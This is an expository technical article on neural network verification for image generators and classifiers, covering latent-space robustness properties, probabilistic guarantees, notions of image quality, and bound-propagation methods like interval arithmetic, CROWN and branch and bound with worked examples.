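# Verifying image generators: what a robustness guarantee for a decoder and classifier says about image quality

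## Generators, classifiers and what a robustness guarantee states

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically how neural networks behave. Its central tool is the verifier, a program that takes a network and a precise statement about it, then tries to prove the statement or find an input for which it is false. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of several categories. Less of it concerns image generators, which turn a short list of numbers into an image. The field's annual competition now includes both kinds of network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists among the test problems a network that draws a car at a given distance ahead and another that slants handwritten digits.

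Handwritten digits are the simplest case. A generator draws them, a classifier labels each drawing with a digit from 0 to 9, and a verifier proves that every drawing generated from a small region of inputs gets the label 7. An undated project write-up, *verification of a VAE & SegNet using NNV*, attached a digit classifier to two image-drawing networks and ran a verifier on the result, partly to find out whether such tools could check that a generator produces useful images. One of the two networks blurred its digits and turned a 9 into an 8. Whether a proof would expose faults like these depends on exactly what the verifier proves and what counts as a good image.

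### Generators and latent space

An autoencoder consists of two networks that run in sequence. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and the decoder turns that list back into an image. Training adjusts both so that the output resembles the original. After training, the decoder works alone as a generator and returns an image for any latent vector, even one the encoder would never produce. The latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors.

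In a plain autoencoder, a random latent vector may well decode to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces this problem. Its encoder outputs a small bell-shaped cloud of latent vectors for each image, and training keeps the clouds close to one standard bell curve around zero, so vectors drawn from that curve mostly decode to plausible images. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) gives an example with only two latent numbers, so the whole space can be plotted. Most digits land inside a circle of radius 3, and images of the same digit cluster together. Where the 4s border on the 9s, a new vector may decode to something that looks like both. A region of latent space that crosses such a border therefore contains images with no correct label, which matters when choosing a region to verify.

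A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. It trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that receives real and generated images and scores how real each one looks. The generator learns to raise the scores of its own images. Without an encoder there is no direct way to find the latent vector behind a given real image, though *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) notes that some extended GANs can do it. The competition's car generator is a conditional GAN, meaning its input also describes the wanted content. One number sets the distance to the car and four more control the surroundings.

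Five numbers can be enough to describe an image of 64 by 64 pixels, because almost all arrangements of pixels are noise and images of one kind of thing differ from each other in only a few ways. A handwritten 7 can vary in slant, size, stroke width and position, and may or may not have a bar across its stem, but describing one does not take 784 separate choices, one for each of its pixels in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The manifold hypothesis generalizes this idea. As *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes it, the data lie on or near a smooth surface inside the much larger space of pixel values, and a small number of coordinates is enough to describe the surroundings of any point on that surface. That number is the intrinsic dimension.

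Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of several image collections. The number of neighbours within a distance *r* of a point grows roughly as *r* to the power of the dimension, so their method estimates the dimension from the distances between images and their nearest neighbours. They got 7 to 13 for MNIST, 9 to 26 for a collection of celebrity faces, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 pixel values each. The ranges come from changing how many neighbours the method counts. As a check, they took a GAN with 128 latent numbers, held all but ten at zero, and found that the estimate for the resulting images settled around ten. The method assumes that images are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods, which nobody can confirm for photographs, so the figures are better read as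 orders of magnitude than as exact counts.

Generators in verification work have latent vectors of about this size. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev used autoencoders with 32 or 64 latent dimensions for 64-by-64-pixel images of faces. Whether a generator with so few inputs can produce every real face is a separate question of coverage.

### The pipeline and its certificate

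The generator *G* turns a latent vector *z* into an image *G(z)*, and the classifier *C* gives that image the label *C(G(z))*. *Verification of Neural Networks*, by Fijalkow and Gupta, describes joining the two as simply wiring the output of one to the input of the other. The result is a single network from latent vector to label, here called the pipeline.

A property of the pipeline has two parts, a set of inputs *Z* and a condition on the output. For the digits it reads:

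**for all *z* in *Z*, *C(G(z))* = 7**

A certificate is a proof that the property holds. *Z* is often a box centred on one latent vector, such as the one the encoder gives for a real 7, and each latent number can vary by up to ε in either direction. The box contains infinitely many vectors, so the verifier can't check them one at a time. A digit classifier outputs ten scores and the label is the digit with the highest one, so the verifier has to show that the score for 7 exceeds each of the other nine throughout the box.

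The condition does not have to concern a label. Mirman and colleagues write the general form as *f*[*X*] ⊆ *Y*: the network *f* sends everything in the set *X* into the set *Y*. In the competition's car problem, *C* is a discriminator that also estimates the distance to the car, and the property requires the estimate to stay in a range centred on the requested distance and slightly wider than the range of requests. (How a verifier establishes such a statement is the subject of a later section.)

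Ordinary robustness has the same logical form but a different input set. The verifier checks only the classifier, and the set is a ball around one real image *x*, containing every image that differs from *x* by at most ε in each pixel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes this as the problem of deciding whether every input in a small neighbourhood of a fixed input has the same label. For small ε, the images in the ball look the same to a person apart from faint noise.

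A small example shows the difference. Suppose images have two pixels, the latent vector is a single number *z*, and *G* generates the image (*z*, *z*/2). The classifier outputs "A" if the first pixel is brighter than the second and "B" otherwise. Let *z* run from 0.4 to 0.8. The first pixel then exceeds the second by *z*/2, which is at least 0.2, so every generated image gets the label A and the property holds. Now take the middle image, (0.6, 0.3), and allow each pixel to change by up to 0.2. This ball contains every image generated from the latent set, but it also contains (0.4, 0.5), which gets the label B. The ball property therefore fails because of an image that *G* cannot generate from any value of *z*.

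So a latent set can be easier to certify than a pixel ball, since it leaves out most of the pixel noise. It can also include much larger changes of the kinds people care about. Mirman and colleagues certified classifiers on whole sequences of images in which a face turns from one side to the other, and no small pixel ball would contain such a sequence. The competition's digit problem has the same purpose. Its generator slants a real digit, and the property covers every slant within a ball in latent space.

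The drawback is that the guarantee is now stated in terms of *G*. It does not cover a real 7 that the generator doesn't produce from any point in *Z*, however similar that 7 looks to one that is covered. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the guarantee's dependence on the quality of the generator as the obvious limitation of the approach.

### Proofs, failed proofs and tests

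A verifier can prove that a property holds, find an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or return an inconclusive result. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property.

A verifier's output is a certificate only if the verifier is sound, and the competition's scoring also gives soundness the most weight. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Incompleteness is a much less serious defect. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of classifiers, describes its usual cause. To save computation, the verifier computes limits that are wider than the network's true range of outputs, and those limits can be too loose to prove something that is true. "Unknown" is therefore not evidence against a pipeline, since the limits may have been too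 loose or the time may have run out.

Completeness without soundness is easy to achieve. Szász and colleagues point out that a program which searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none will approve every true property, but also some false ones. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, works by sampling and optimisation and reports properties as holding. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Anyone judging a finished verification should find out whether the tool that reported "verified" is sound.

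Random sampling can also miss failures. Suppose someone draws 10,000 latent vectors at random from *Z* and the classifier labels all 10,000 resulting images 7. If one vector in 10,000 gave a different label, the test would still miss all such vectors about 37% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 10,000). Sampling works well for estimating the share of correct labels, which is how Fijalkow and Gupta use it. They estimate that 10,000 samples give that share to within about one percentage point. Mirman and colleagues compared such estimates with their own verifier, which can also compute bounds on a share. The sampling interval held with 99.99% confidence, while the verifier's bounds held with certainty.

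Better search methods find more counterexamples but can still miss some. *SoundnessBench* (2024) presents 26 networks trained to misbehave on 206 known inputs while behaving well almost everywhere else. Standard attacks, which follow the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, tend to miss these inputs. A verifier that certifies a network as correct on a region containing one of them has a bug, whereas an attack that misses them may be working as designed.

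Even sound verifiers prove properties of the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, but the network in use runs on rounded arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. For example, in double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right but 1 when the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues exploited this to deliberately build networks whose behaviour depends on the machine they run on, and every verifier they tested failed to detect it. In a pipeline trained without such tampering, rounding matters mostly when the proof holds by a very small margin.

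### Four meanings of image quality

"Good" has at least four meanings for a generated image, and a generator can do well on one while failing another.

Closeness is resemblance to a particular reference image. If the encoder receives a crisp 7 and the decoder returns a blurred one, the blur reduces closeness. The usual measure is the reconstruction error, the distance between original and copy summed over pixels.

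Realism is whether the image could pass for a real one, without comparing it to a particular original. A legible 7 fails on realism if its strokes have a woven texture that no pen leaves. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves that in image restoration there is a tradeoff between realism and closeness, whatever distance measure is used. For example, when a damaged image could have come from several different sharp 7s, the guess with the smallest average squared error is the average of them all, a blur that resembles no real 7. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) gives the opposite extreme, a decoder that ignores its input and outputs a random real image each time, which makes its realism perfect but its closeness very poor.

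An image has the right content if it shows what the user asked for. If the user asked for a 7, a clear, well-drawn 1 fails only on content, unless it also had to match a reference image. The property *C(G(z))* = 7 comes closest to checking content, because a label describes content, but only as far as the classifier's labels can be trusted. People easily separate content from realism. Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to grade 100 digits from a GAN and to name each one. The graders identified 96 correctly, but all five agreed on "near-perfect" for only 63.

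Variety can only be judged across a set of images. A generator that draws the same excellent 7 for every latent vector has no variety, but a single image would not reveal this. The generator would also satisfy the property for any *Z*, as long as the classifier labels that image 7. However, as *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) observes, random noise is highly diverse, so a variety score is informative only if the generator's images are already coherent and on topic.

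Researchers therefore report several numbers when they evaluate generators. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses separate groups of measures for agreement with the request, diversity and realism, because no single measure captures all three. But the measures are unreliable. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, put six pairs of realism and diversity measures through simple artificial tests with known answers, such as a generator that leaves out nine of the ten clusters in the real data. Every measure failed many of the tests.

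## Choosing the property to prove about a generator

A property consists of a set of latent vectors and a condition on the output, and the verifier takes both as given. A sound proof can therefore be useless, either because the set leaves out the vectors that produce the images that matter or because bad images also meet the condition.

### The set of latent vectors

The simplest choice is a box around the encoding of one image. Its size, ε, needs care because latent coordinates have no natural unit. A change of 0.3 in one coordinate might barely thicken a stroke, while the same change in another might turn a 4 into a 9. Before fixing ε, it makes sense to decode some vectors from the edge of the box and look at the images. The competition's slanted digits avoid part of this problem. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the generator receives the original digit as a separate input, so the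 latent vector only has to describe the slant. Another network picks the centre of the ball of latent vectors.

A line between two encodings is a smaller set. Mirman and colleagues encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image as *e*₁ and *e*₂, then took every point *e*₁ + α(*e*₂ − *e*₁) with α between 0 and 1. The decoded images show the head turning. Only α varies, so a person can check the whole set by looking at a strip of images, but the proof covers only that line. The line can also start at one encoding and follow a direction that represents a feature, such as a mustache. Moving in such a direction may change other features too. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by retraining the generator slightly, so that each direction gradually changes one feature without changing the others.

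When a generator's input has a clear meaning, such as the distance given to the car generator, the set can be a range of that input. Another network in the competition draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. It also takes two latent numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent changes in the surroundings. A property over such a range is easy to understand because it covers every position up to a given number of metres from the line. Whether the images show those positions correctly depends on the generator.

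All these sets are small, hand-picked regions. In normal use, a generator receives latent vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, so the obvious next step is to extend the set to every vector it could receive.

### Worst cases and random draws

Gaussian latent variables have no upper or lower limit. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) observe in *Verification of deep probabilistic models* that a model can output garbage when those variables take extreme values, which is possible but unlikely. A useful property that must hold for all latent vectors is therefore false for almost any generator, but the counterexample would be an image the generator will almost never produce.

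Even after cutting off the extremes, a worst-case proof has to cover latent vectors much longer than typical draws. If each of 32 latent numbers is limited to between −4 and 4, the resulting box contains about 99.8% of random draws. But its corners lie about 22.6 from the centre, four times as far as a typical draw, which lies about 5.7 away. Shrinking the range to ±3 brings the corners closer but leaves out 8% of draws.

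Dvijotham and colleagues instead allow a small probability of failure. Their decoder *f* has two inputs, the latent vector *z* and a conditioning input *x*, which carries whatever the user specifies. The property is:

**for every *x* in *X*, P( *c*ᵀ*f*(*x*, *z*) + *d* ≥ 0 ) ≤ ε**

Here *z* is a random Gaussian draw, *c* is a list of weights with one entry for each output number, and *d* is a constant. The expression inside the brackets is positive when the output breaks the condition. To limit one pixel's brightness to 0.2, we set its weight to 1, all other weights to 0 and *d* to −0.2. The property then holds if, for every permitted *x*, the pixel exceeds 0.2 in at most a share ε of draws. The guarantee therefore covers the worst case over *x*, which the user controls, and limits the probability of failure over *z*.

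Each property of this kind limits one weighted sum of outputs. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, so limiting all of them takes 784 properties, and their failure probabilities can add up. To keep the total failure probability below 1%, each property needs an ε of about 0.0013%.

Dvijotham and colleagues compute a guaranteed limit on this probability as follows:

1. Choose a box [α, β] for the latent vector.
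2. Compute upper and lower limits for every value in every layer, for all *z* in the box and all *x* in *X*.
3. Use these limits to build a simpler function *G*(λ, *z*) that is never smaller than *c*ᵀ*f*(*x*, *z*) + *d* in the box. The method is Lagrangian duality, which replaces a hard maximisation with an easier one whose answer is never too low. The multipliers λ are adjustable, and any choice of them gives a valid limit.
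4. Write *G* as *g*(λ) + ν₀ᵀ*z*, a constant plus a weighted sum of the latent numbers. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, so a standard formula gives the probability that *G* is positive.
5. Add the probability that *z* falls outside the box, and count all those draws as failures.

The result is:

**P(failure) ≤ ½ erfc( −*g*(λ) / (√2 ‖ν₀‖) ) + P( *z* outside [α, β] )**

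The first term is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds −*g*(λ)/‖ν₀‖. If that ratio is 3, the term is 0.13%. With 32 latent numbers and a box of ±4, the second term is 0.20%, so the generator fails in at most about 0.34% of draws. A wider box makes the second term smaller but loosens the limits from step 2, which makes the first term larger. Gradient descent adjusts λ and the box together to minimize their sum. Because *G* is a limit for all *x* at once, the calculation also proves more than the definition requires, since it shows that a single draw rarely fails for even one *x* in *X*.

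Dvijotham and colleagues experimented with a neural process, a network that receives a few points of an unknown curve and predicts the rest. Its latent vector selects one of the many curves that fit the points. They trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which climb from 0 to 1, and its decoder had three hidden layers of 64 units. They divided the horizontal axis into intervals of width 0.02. For each interval, they computed the lowest ceiling that the prediction stays under with at least 99% probability, and the highest floor that it stays above. Both rose from left to right, as expected. This does not prove that every sampled curve rises, because a curve can dip and still stay between floor and ceiling. The paper shows how to write "the curve rises" as a property, but the experiment tests only floors and ceilings and involves no images. The paper leaves GANs to future work.

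Mirman and colleagues applied probabilistic properties to images, with the random draw restricted to a line. In one test, they added a mustache to a face step by step and checked whether a detector kept its answer for "no beard". The worst-case property fails because the answer changes somewhere on the line. The probabilistic version is much more informative, since it shows that the answer stays the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. Dvijotham and colleagues give only an upper limit on the failure probability. With a lower limit as well, the gap between the two shows how loose the calculation is.

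Proving both a lower and an upper limit on a probability is still difficult when the inputs follow a full Gaussian. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes, proves that some are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and adds up the probabilities of each group. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network with 5 inputs, it proved in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output is between 98.5% and 100%. For rocket-landing networks with 9 inputs, the gap between the two limits ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, and a 65-point gap leaves the probability very uncertain. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the face generators had 32 or 64 inputs.

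These probabilities also depend on the assumed distribution. A certificate for standard Gaussian latent vectors does not apply if the deployed system gets its latent vectors another way, such as by encoding photographs. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) addresses part of this problem with properties that must hold for every distribution in a given set.

### Correctness over a whole class

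Fijalkow and Gupta used random draws to define what it means for a classifier to be right about a whole class of images. They train a separate generator *G*꜀ for each class *c*, so the correct label of every generated image is known in advance. A classifier *C* is δ-correct if, for each class,

**P( *C*(*G*꜀(*z*)) = *c* ) ≥ 1 − δ**

It is (ε, δ)-robust if the label also holds in a neighbourhood of almost every draw:

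**P( *C*(*G*꜀(*z*′)) = *c* for every *z*′ within ε of *z* ) ≥ 1 − δ**

Eight digit classifiers were tested for correctness on images sampled from GANs. All eight scored above 99% on the standard MNIST test images. On digits from GANs trained on ordinary MNIST, they scored between 97.8% and 99.6%. On digits from GANs whose training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits, they scored between 92.8% and 97.7%. The generated images therefore distinguished the classifiers better than the test set did. Training the largest ordinary classifier on data with the same kinds of changes raised its score on the harder digits from 93.8% to 97.7%.

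The scores mix the classifier's errors with the generator's. When people graded 100 generated digits, 4 were rubbish or misidentified, so Fijalkow and Gupta argue that a classifier needs to score about 96% to match human perception. Every classifier exceeded that on the ordinary GANs. If those GANs produce a similar share of bad digits, the differences between 97.8% and 99.6% may come mostly from images that have no clear label. With a sample of only 100, the true share of bad digits could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

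The choice of generator could matter too. To test this, Fijalkow and Gupta trained two GANs on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit and got nearly the same scores from both. This is good evidence that the particular training images matter little. But both GANs came from the same training procedure and the same collection of digits, so if GANs trained this way never produce some style of 7, comparing the two would not reveal it.

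Robustness took too long to measure. A verifier needs between dozens of seconds and a few minutes to check each neighbourhood, and a good estimate requires tens of thousands of checks. At one minute each, 10,000 checks would take a week for one classifier. Even then, the guarantee would combine a proof for each neighbourhood with a statistical estimate of how many neighbourhoods pass. Fijalkow and Gupta instead searched for counterexamples, which are pairs of nearby latent vectors whose images get different labels. Their attacks found some in under a minute, including against a classifier trained to resist attacks.

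*GREAT Score* (2023) uses an average instead of the share of successes. It scores each generated image by how much pixel change the classifier is guaranteed to withstand, or zero if the classifier mislabels the image, and averages the scores over Gaussian draws. An average is convenient for ranking classifiers, but it can be high even if some images have no margin.

### Formulas for plans, networks for images

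The condition on the output is easiest to write when each output number has a meaning. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) worked with generators that output a path, a list of positions for a vehicle or drone. They defined "safe" in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. In one task, the path must stay outside four obstacles and eventually enter a small square around the goal and remain there. Each part is a comparison between coordinates, so they could attach the whole formula to the generator as extra computation and run a verifier on the combined computation.

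The original GANs satisfied the formulas in only 8% to 47% of draws, even where every training path was safe. Giacomarra and colleagues changed how latent vectors were drawn, without retraining the GANs. They searched for a latent vector whose path satisfies the formula by a wide margin, put a small box around it, and enlarged the box while the verifier could still prove every path in it safe. After building up to 20 such boxes, they drew latent vectors only from inside them, keeping the original relative probabilities. All the resulting paths were safe, compared with 72% to 100% for a gradient search without a proof.

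The verified boxes cover only a small part of the latent space, so the generator produces a narrower range of outputs. Each proof also applies to only one starting position, and a new position needs a new search. The same method worked for diffusion models, which generate their output by removing noise in several steps, but only with six steps and shorter paths. One round of verification took about two hours, compared with two minutes for a GAN, and the three-dimensional drone task was not feasible.

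Nobody can write a comparable formula for "looks like a real 7". *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes simulators as a source of specifications, notes that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but that few make sense and one cannot describe which ones. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. A formula would have to capture every position, shape and orientation of a sign in terms of pixels, and anyone who had one could detect stop signs without machine learning.

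In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than of each part, for example by requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from other objects. The taxiing problem takes this approach. The generator feeds its image to the aircraft's steering network and the property limits the steering output, so nobody has to define a good picture of a taxiway. The proof therefore provides little information about the picture.

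When the property concerns what the image shows, the usual solution is a second network, which Xie and colleagues call a specification network. In their example, one network detects stop signs, and the property requires the car's network to brake whenever the detector finds one. They advise training the detector on different data from the network under test, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two do not share systematic errors. The same advice applies to generators, because a classifier trained on the same digits as the generator may accept the generator's malformed strokes.

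A discriminator is the least independent way to judge a generator's images, because the generator was trained to raise the discriminator's score. The competition's car discriminator outputs a real-or-fake score and a distance, but the property uses only the distance. A verifier could also prove that the realism score stays above a threshold, but this would be weak evidence of realism unless the score came from a network that played no part in training the generator.

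A property about a predicted quantity can also hold for a generator that ignores the request. Suppose the requested distances run from 9 to 11 metres and the property allows estimates from 8.5 to 11.5. A generator that draws a car at 11 metres for every request satisfies it. Narrow ranges reduce this problem, but comparing the estimate directly with the request is better. In the taxiing problem, an extra connection similarly carries the network's inputs through to its output, so the permitted output can depend on the input.

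### What each condition covers

The table compares five conditions with three of the four meanings of image quality. Limits on pixels and on reconstruction error come up again in the section on proofs about the images themselves.

| Condition on the output | Closeness to a reference | Realism | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel stays within limits | Yes, if the limits surround a reference image | Rules out only gross faults, such as stray marks in the background | Only if the limits are tight enough to exclude other content |
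| Reconstruction error stays below a threshold | Yes | No, a blurred copy can pass | Only if the threshold is tight enough to exclude other content |
| The label stays the same | No | No | Yes, as far as the classifier is right |
| A predicted quantity stays in a range | No | No | One feature, as far as the predictor is right |
| A realism score stays above a threshold | No | Yes, as far as the scoring network is right | No |

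None of these conditions covers variety, because each concerns the image from a single latent vector and variety is a property of many images. Researchers measure variety on large samples, often 50,000 images, and even then the scores can mislead. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) calculated that a program would need to memorise and replay only 32 training images to beat a well-trained GAN on the Inception Score, a common measure.

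A property can, however, compare two latent vectors, for example by requiring that any two vectors a certain distance apart produce images that differ by at least a given amount. Proving this would rule out a generator that always draws the same image. It would not show that the differences are meaningful, because a generator that drew the same 7 with different background noise could also pass. The competition's older property language could not express a property like this, which uses the same network twice, and Ladner and colleagues report that its designers wrote the 2026 version partly to remove that limit.

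## Proving that a classifier gives one answer on a whole set of generated images

To prove that every latent vector in a box gets the label 7, a verifier adds a final layer to the pipeline that subtracts each of the other nine scores from the score for 7. It then computes a lower bound on each of the nine differences, a number that the difference cannot fall below for any latent vector in the box. The property holds if all nine bounds are positive, but if any bound is negative, it may or may not hold. Verification methods differ mainly in how close their bounds are to the real minimum and how long they take.

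The networks below are small enough to check by hand. They contain only weighted sums and the ReLU, a non-linear step that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, starting from the latent box and moving forward one layer at a time. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of the inputs with negative weights, and the lower limit uses the opposite choice. For a ReLU, the verifier applies the ReLU to both limits.

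Take a decoder that turns one latent number *z*, between −1 and 1, into an image with two pixels, followed by a classifier with one score:

**x₁ = 1 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)**

**x₂ = 1 − ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)**

**s = x₁ + x₂ − 1**

The property is that *s* stays positive. ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) is simply *z*, so the pixels are 1 + *z* and 1 − *z*. As one gets brighter the other gets darker by the same amount, so they always add up to 2 and *s* is always 1. Interval arithmetic goes as follows:

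1. Both *z* and −*z* lie between −1 and 1.
2. Both ReLUs therefore return something between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible value of x₁ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the highest is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The same holds for x₂.
4. The lowest possible value of *s* is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

The lower bound is −1, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The image with both pixels at 0 scores −1, but the decoder never generates that image.

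The pixel ranges are exact, because each pixel takes every value from 0 to 2, but they leave out the fact that x₂ is 2 whenever x₁ is 0. If someone first computes the range of every pixel and then checks the classifier on all images within those ranges, no sound verifier can complete the proof, because the images now include the black image, which the classifier scores −1.

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute bounds, but it gives the loosest ones. Each layer makes them looser, and on deep networks they often become too wide to be useful, as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*.

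### Carrying linear expressions back to the latent vector

Linear bound propagation works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a formula in the previous layer's values, then substitutes the formulas for those values, and repeats this until only the latent vector is left. In the example, *s* = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting the decoder's formulas for the two pixels gives ReLU(z) a weight of +1 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so it cancels, and so does ReLU(−z). This gives the exact result, *s* = 1, without using bounds on either pixel.

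The proof works only if the verifier has the decoder and the classifier as one network. If the classifier takes rescaled pixel values, the rescaling has to be included as a layer between the two, or the proof will apply to a different pipeline from the one in use.

In a real pipeline the cancellation is only partial, because the classifier has ReLUs of its own. The verifier has to replace them with something linear before it can carry an expression past them. The method known as CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a lower bound on the output, the steps are:

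1. Find limits *l* and *u* on the input *v* of every ReLU. Interval arithmetic gives a first set, and running the steps below on each layer in turn gives tighter ones.
2. If *l* is at least 0, replace the ReLU with *v*. If *u* is at most 0, replace it with 0. Both replacements are exact.
3. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, meaning its input can have either sign. Its output lies below the line *u*(*v* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*) and above the line α*v*, for any slope α from 0 to 1.
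4. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last ReLUs. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line, so that the sum can only get smaller.
5. Repeat for earlier layers until the expression has the form *a*·*z* + *c*, where *a* is a list of weights on the latent numbers.
6. Take the minimum over the latent set. For a box with centre *z*₀ and half-width ε, it is *a*·*z*₀ − ε(|*a*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ|) + *c*. For a round ball of radius ε, the Euclidean length of *a* replaces the sum in brackets.

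A second network shows where the lines lose accuracy. Its score, again for *z* between −1 and 1, is:

**h = 0.6 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z + 0.5)**

The true minimum is 0.1, which *h* reaches at *z* = 0 and keeps for every larger *z*. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9. For the linear method, both ReLUs are unstable. ReLU(z + 0.5) has a negative weight, and its input runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so its upper line is 0.75(*z* + 1). ReLU(z) has a positive weight and gets the lower line α*z*. Putting these together gives:

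**h ≥ 0.6 + αz − 0.75(z + 1) = −0.15 + (α − 0.75)z**

The minimum of the right-hand side over the range of *z* is −0.15 − |α − 0.75|, where α is the slope. A slope of 0 gives −0.90, which is no better than intervals, and a slope of 1 gives −0.40. DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN, uses only these two slopes. The best slope is 0.75, which gives −0.15.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can tune the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any point without becoming unsound. This method, called α-CROWN, still can't prove the property here. Neither can a linear-programming solver, which takes more computation and uses the lower lines of slope 0 and slope 1 at the same time. It also gets a bound of −0.15, because at *z* = 0 both lower lines give 0 while the upper line for the other ReLU gives 0.75.

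The bounding lines must suit the activation function. Some decoders use the PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope instead of returning 0. If that slope is 0.25, an input of −1 gives −0.25. The ReLU's lower line with α = 0 gives 0 there, which is too high, so a verifier that reused the ReLU's lines would be unsound. Le and colleagues derive correct lines for the PReLU, with the lower line's slope between the learned slope and 1. Replacing each PReLU with a ReLU would avoid the problem, but the verifier would then check a different decoder. In their tests, a decoder with ReLUs had an average pixel error 23% to 29% higher than one with PReLUs.

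They also measured the benefit of tracking how latent numbers change together. Their decoder reconstructs images sent by radio. Its latent numbers come in pairs, each pair a point in a plane, and imperfect correction at the receiver rotates all the points by the same unknown angle. Separate limits on every latent number would allow each point to rotate by a different angle. Le and colleagues instead put a layer in front of the decoder that calculates all the rotated points from the rotation. In their largest decoder, this replaced 512 intervals for the rotation with 2, alongside the limits on radio noise. The median bound on the average pixel error fell from 0.46 to 0.27. When the angle could be off by up to 10 degrees either way, they certified 192 cases instead of 19. Both comparisons used decoders trained for low sensitivity.

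### Splitting the problem

When the bound is inconclusive, a verifier can cut the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This is branch and bound. In the network for *h*, cutting the range at *z* = 0 is enough:

- For *z* from 0 to 1, neither ReLU ever has a negative input, so both become exact, and *h* = 0.6 + *z* − (*z* + 0.5) = 0.1.
- For *z* from −1 to 0, ReLU(z) is 0. The input of the other ReLU runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5(*z* + 1). That gives *h* ≥ 0.1 − 0.5*z*, which is at least 0.1 because *z* is not positive.

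Both halves have a positive bound, so the property holds on the whole range.

| Method for *h* on −1 ≤ *z* ≤ 1 | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.90 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | −0.90 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | −0.40 |
| Linear bounds, best slope (0.75) | −0.15 |
| Linear bounds after a cut at *z* = 0 | 0.10 |
| True minimum | 0.10 |

Where the verifier cuts affects how many cuts it needs. After a cut at *z* = 0.5, the bound on the right-hand piece is 0.1, but the best bound on the left-hand piece is about −0.07, so the verifier has to cut again. Verifiers therefore use rules to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the bound, and they choose the cut with the largest estimated improvement.

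Cutting the latent box into smaller boxes suits generators with few inputs. With five latent numbers, as in the competition's car generator, dividing each range into four gives 1,024 boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, states that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. With 32 latent numbers, even halving each range gives about 4.3 billion boxes. Verifiers can instead cut just the ranges that matter most, but that helps little if most ranges matter.

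The verifier can instead split on a neuron. It picks an unstable ReLU and considers two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the whole network is linear in each case, which makes the method complete. However, *N* unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᴺ cases.

In a deep network, the latent vectors that belong to one such case do not form a box, so the verifier can't shrink the box to match them, and its linear bounds don't reflect the restriction. For example, suppose the verifier assumes *z* ≥ 0 in the network for *h*, and so replaces ReLU(*z*) with *z*, but still lets *z* range from −1 to 1. The bound becomes −0.15 + 0.25*z*. Its minimum is −0.40 at *z* = −1, a point the case excludes, so the split gives a looser bound than tuning the slope does.

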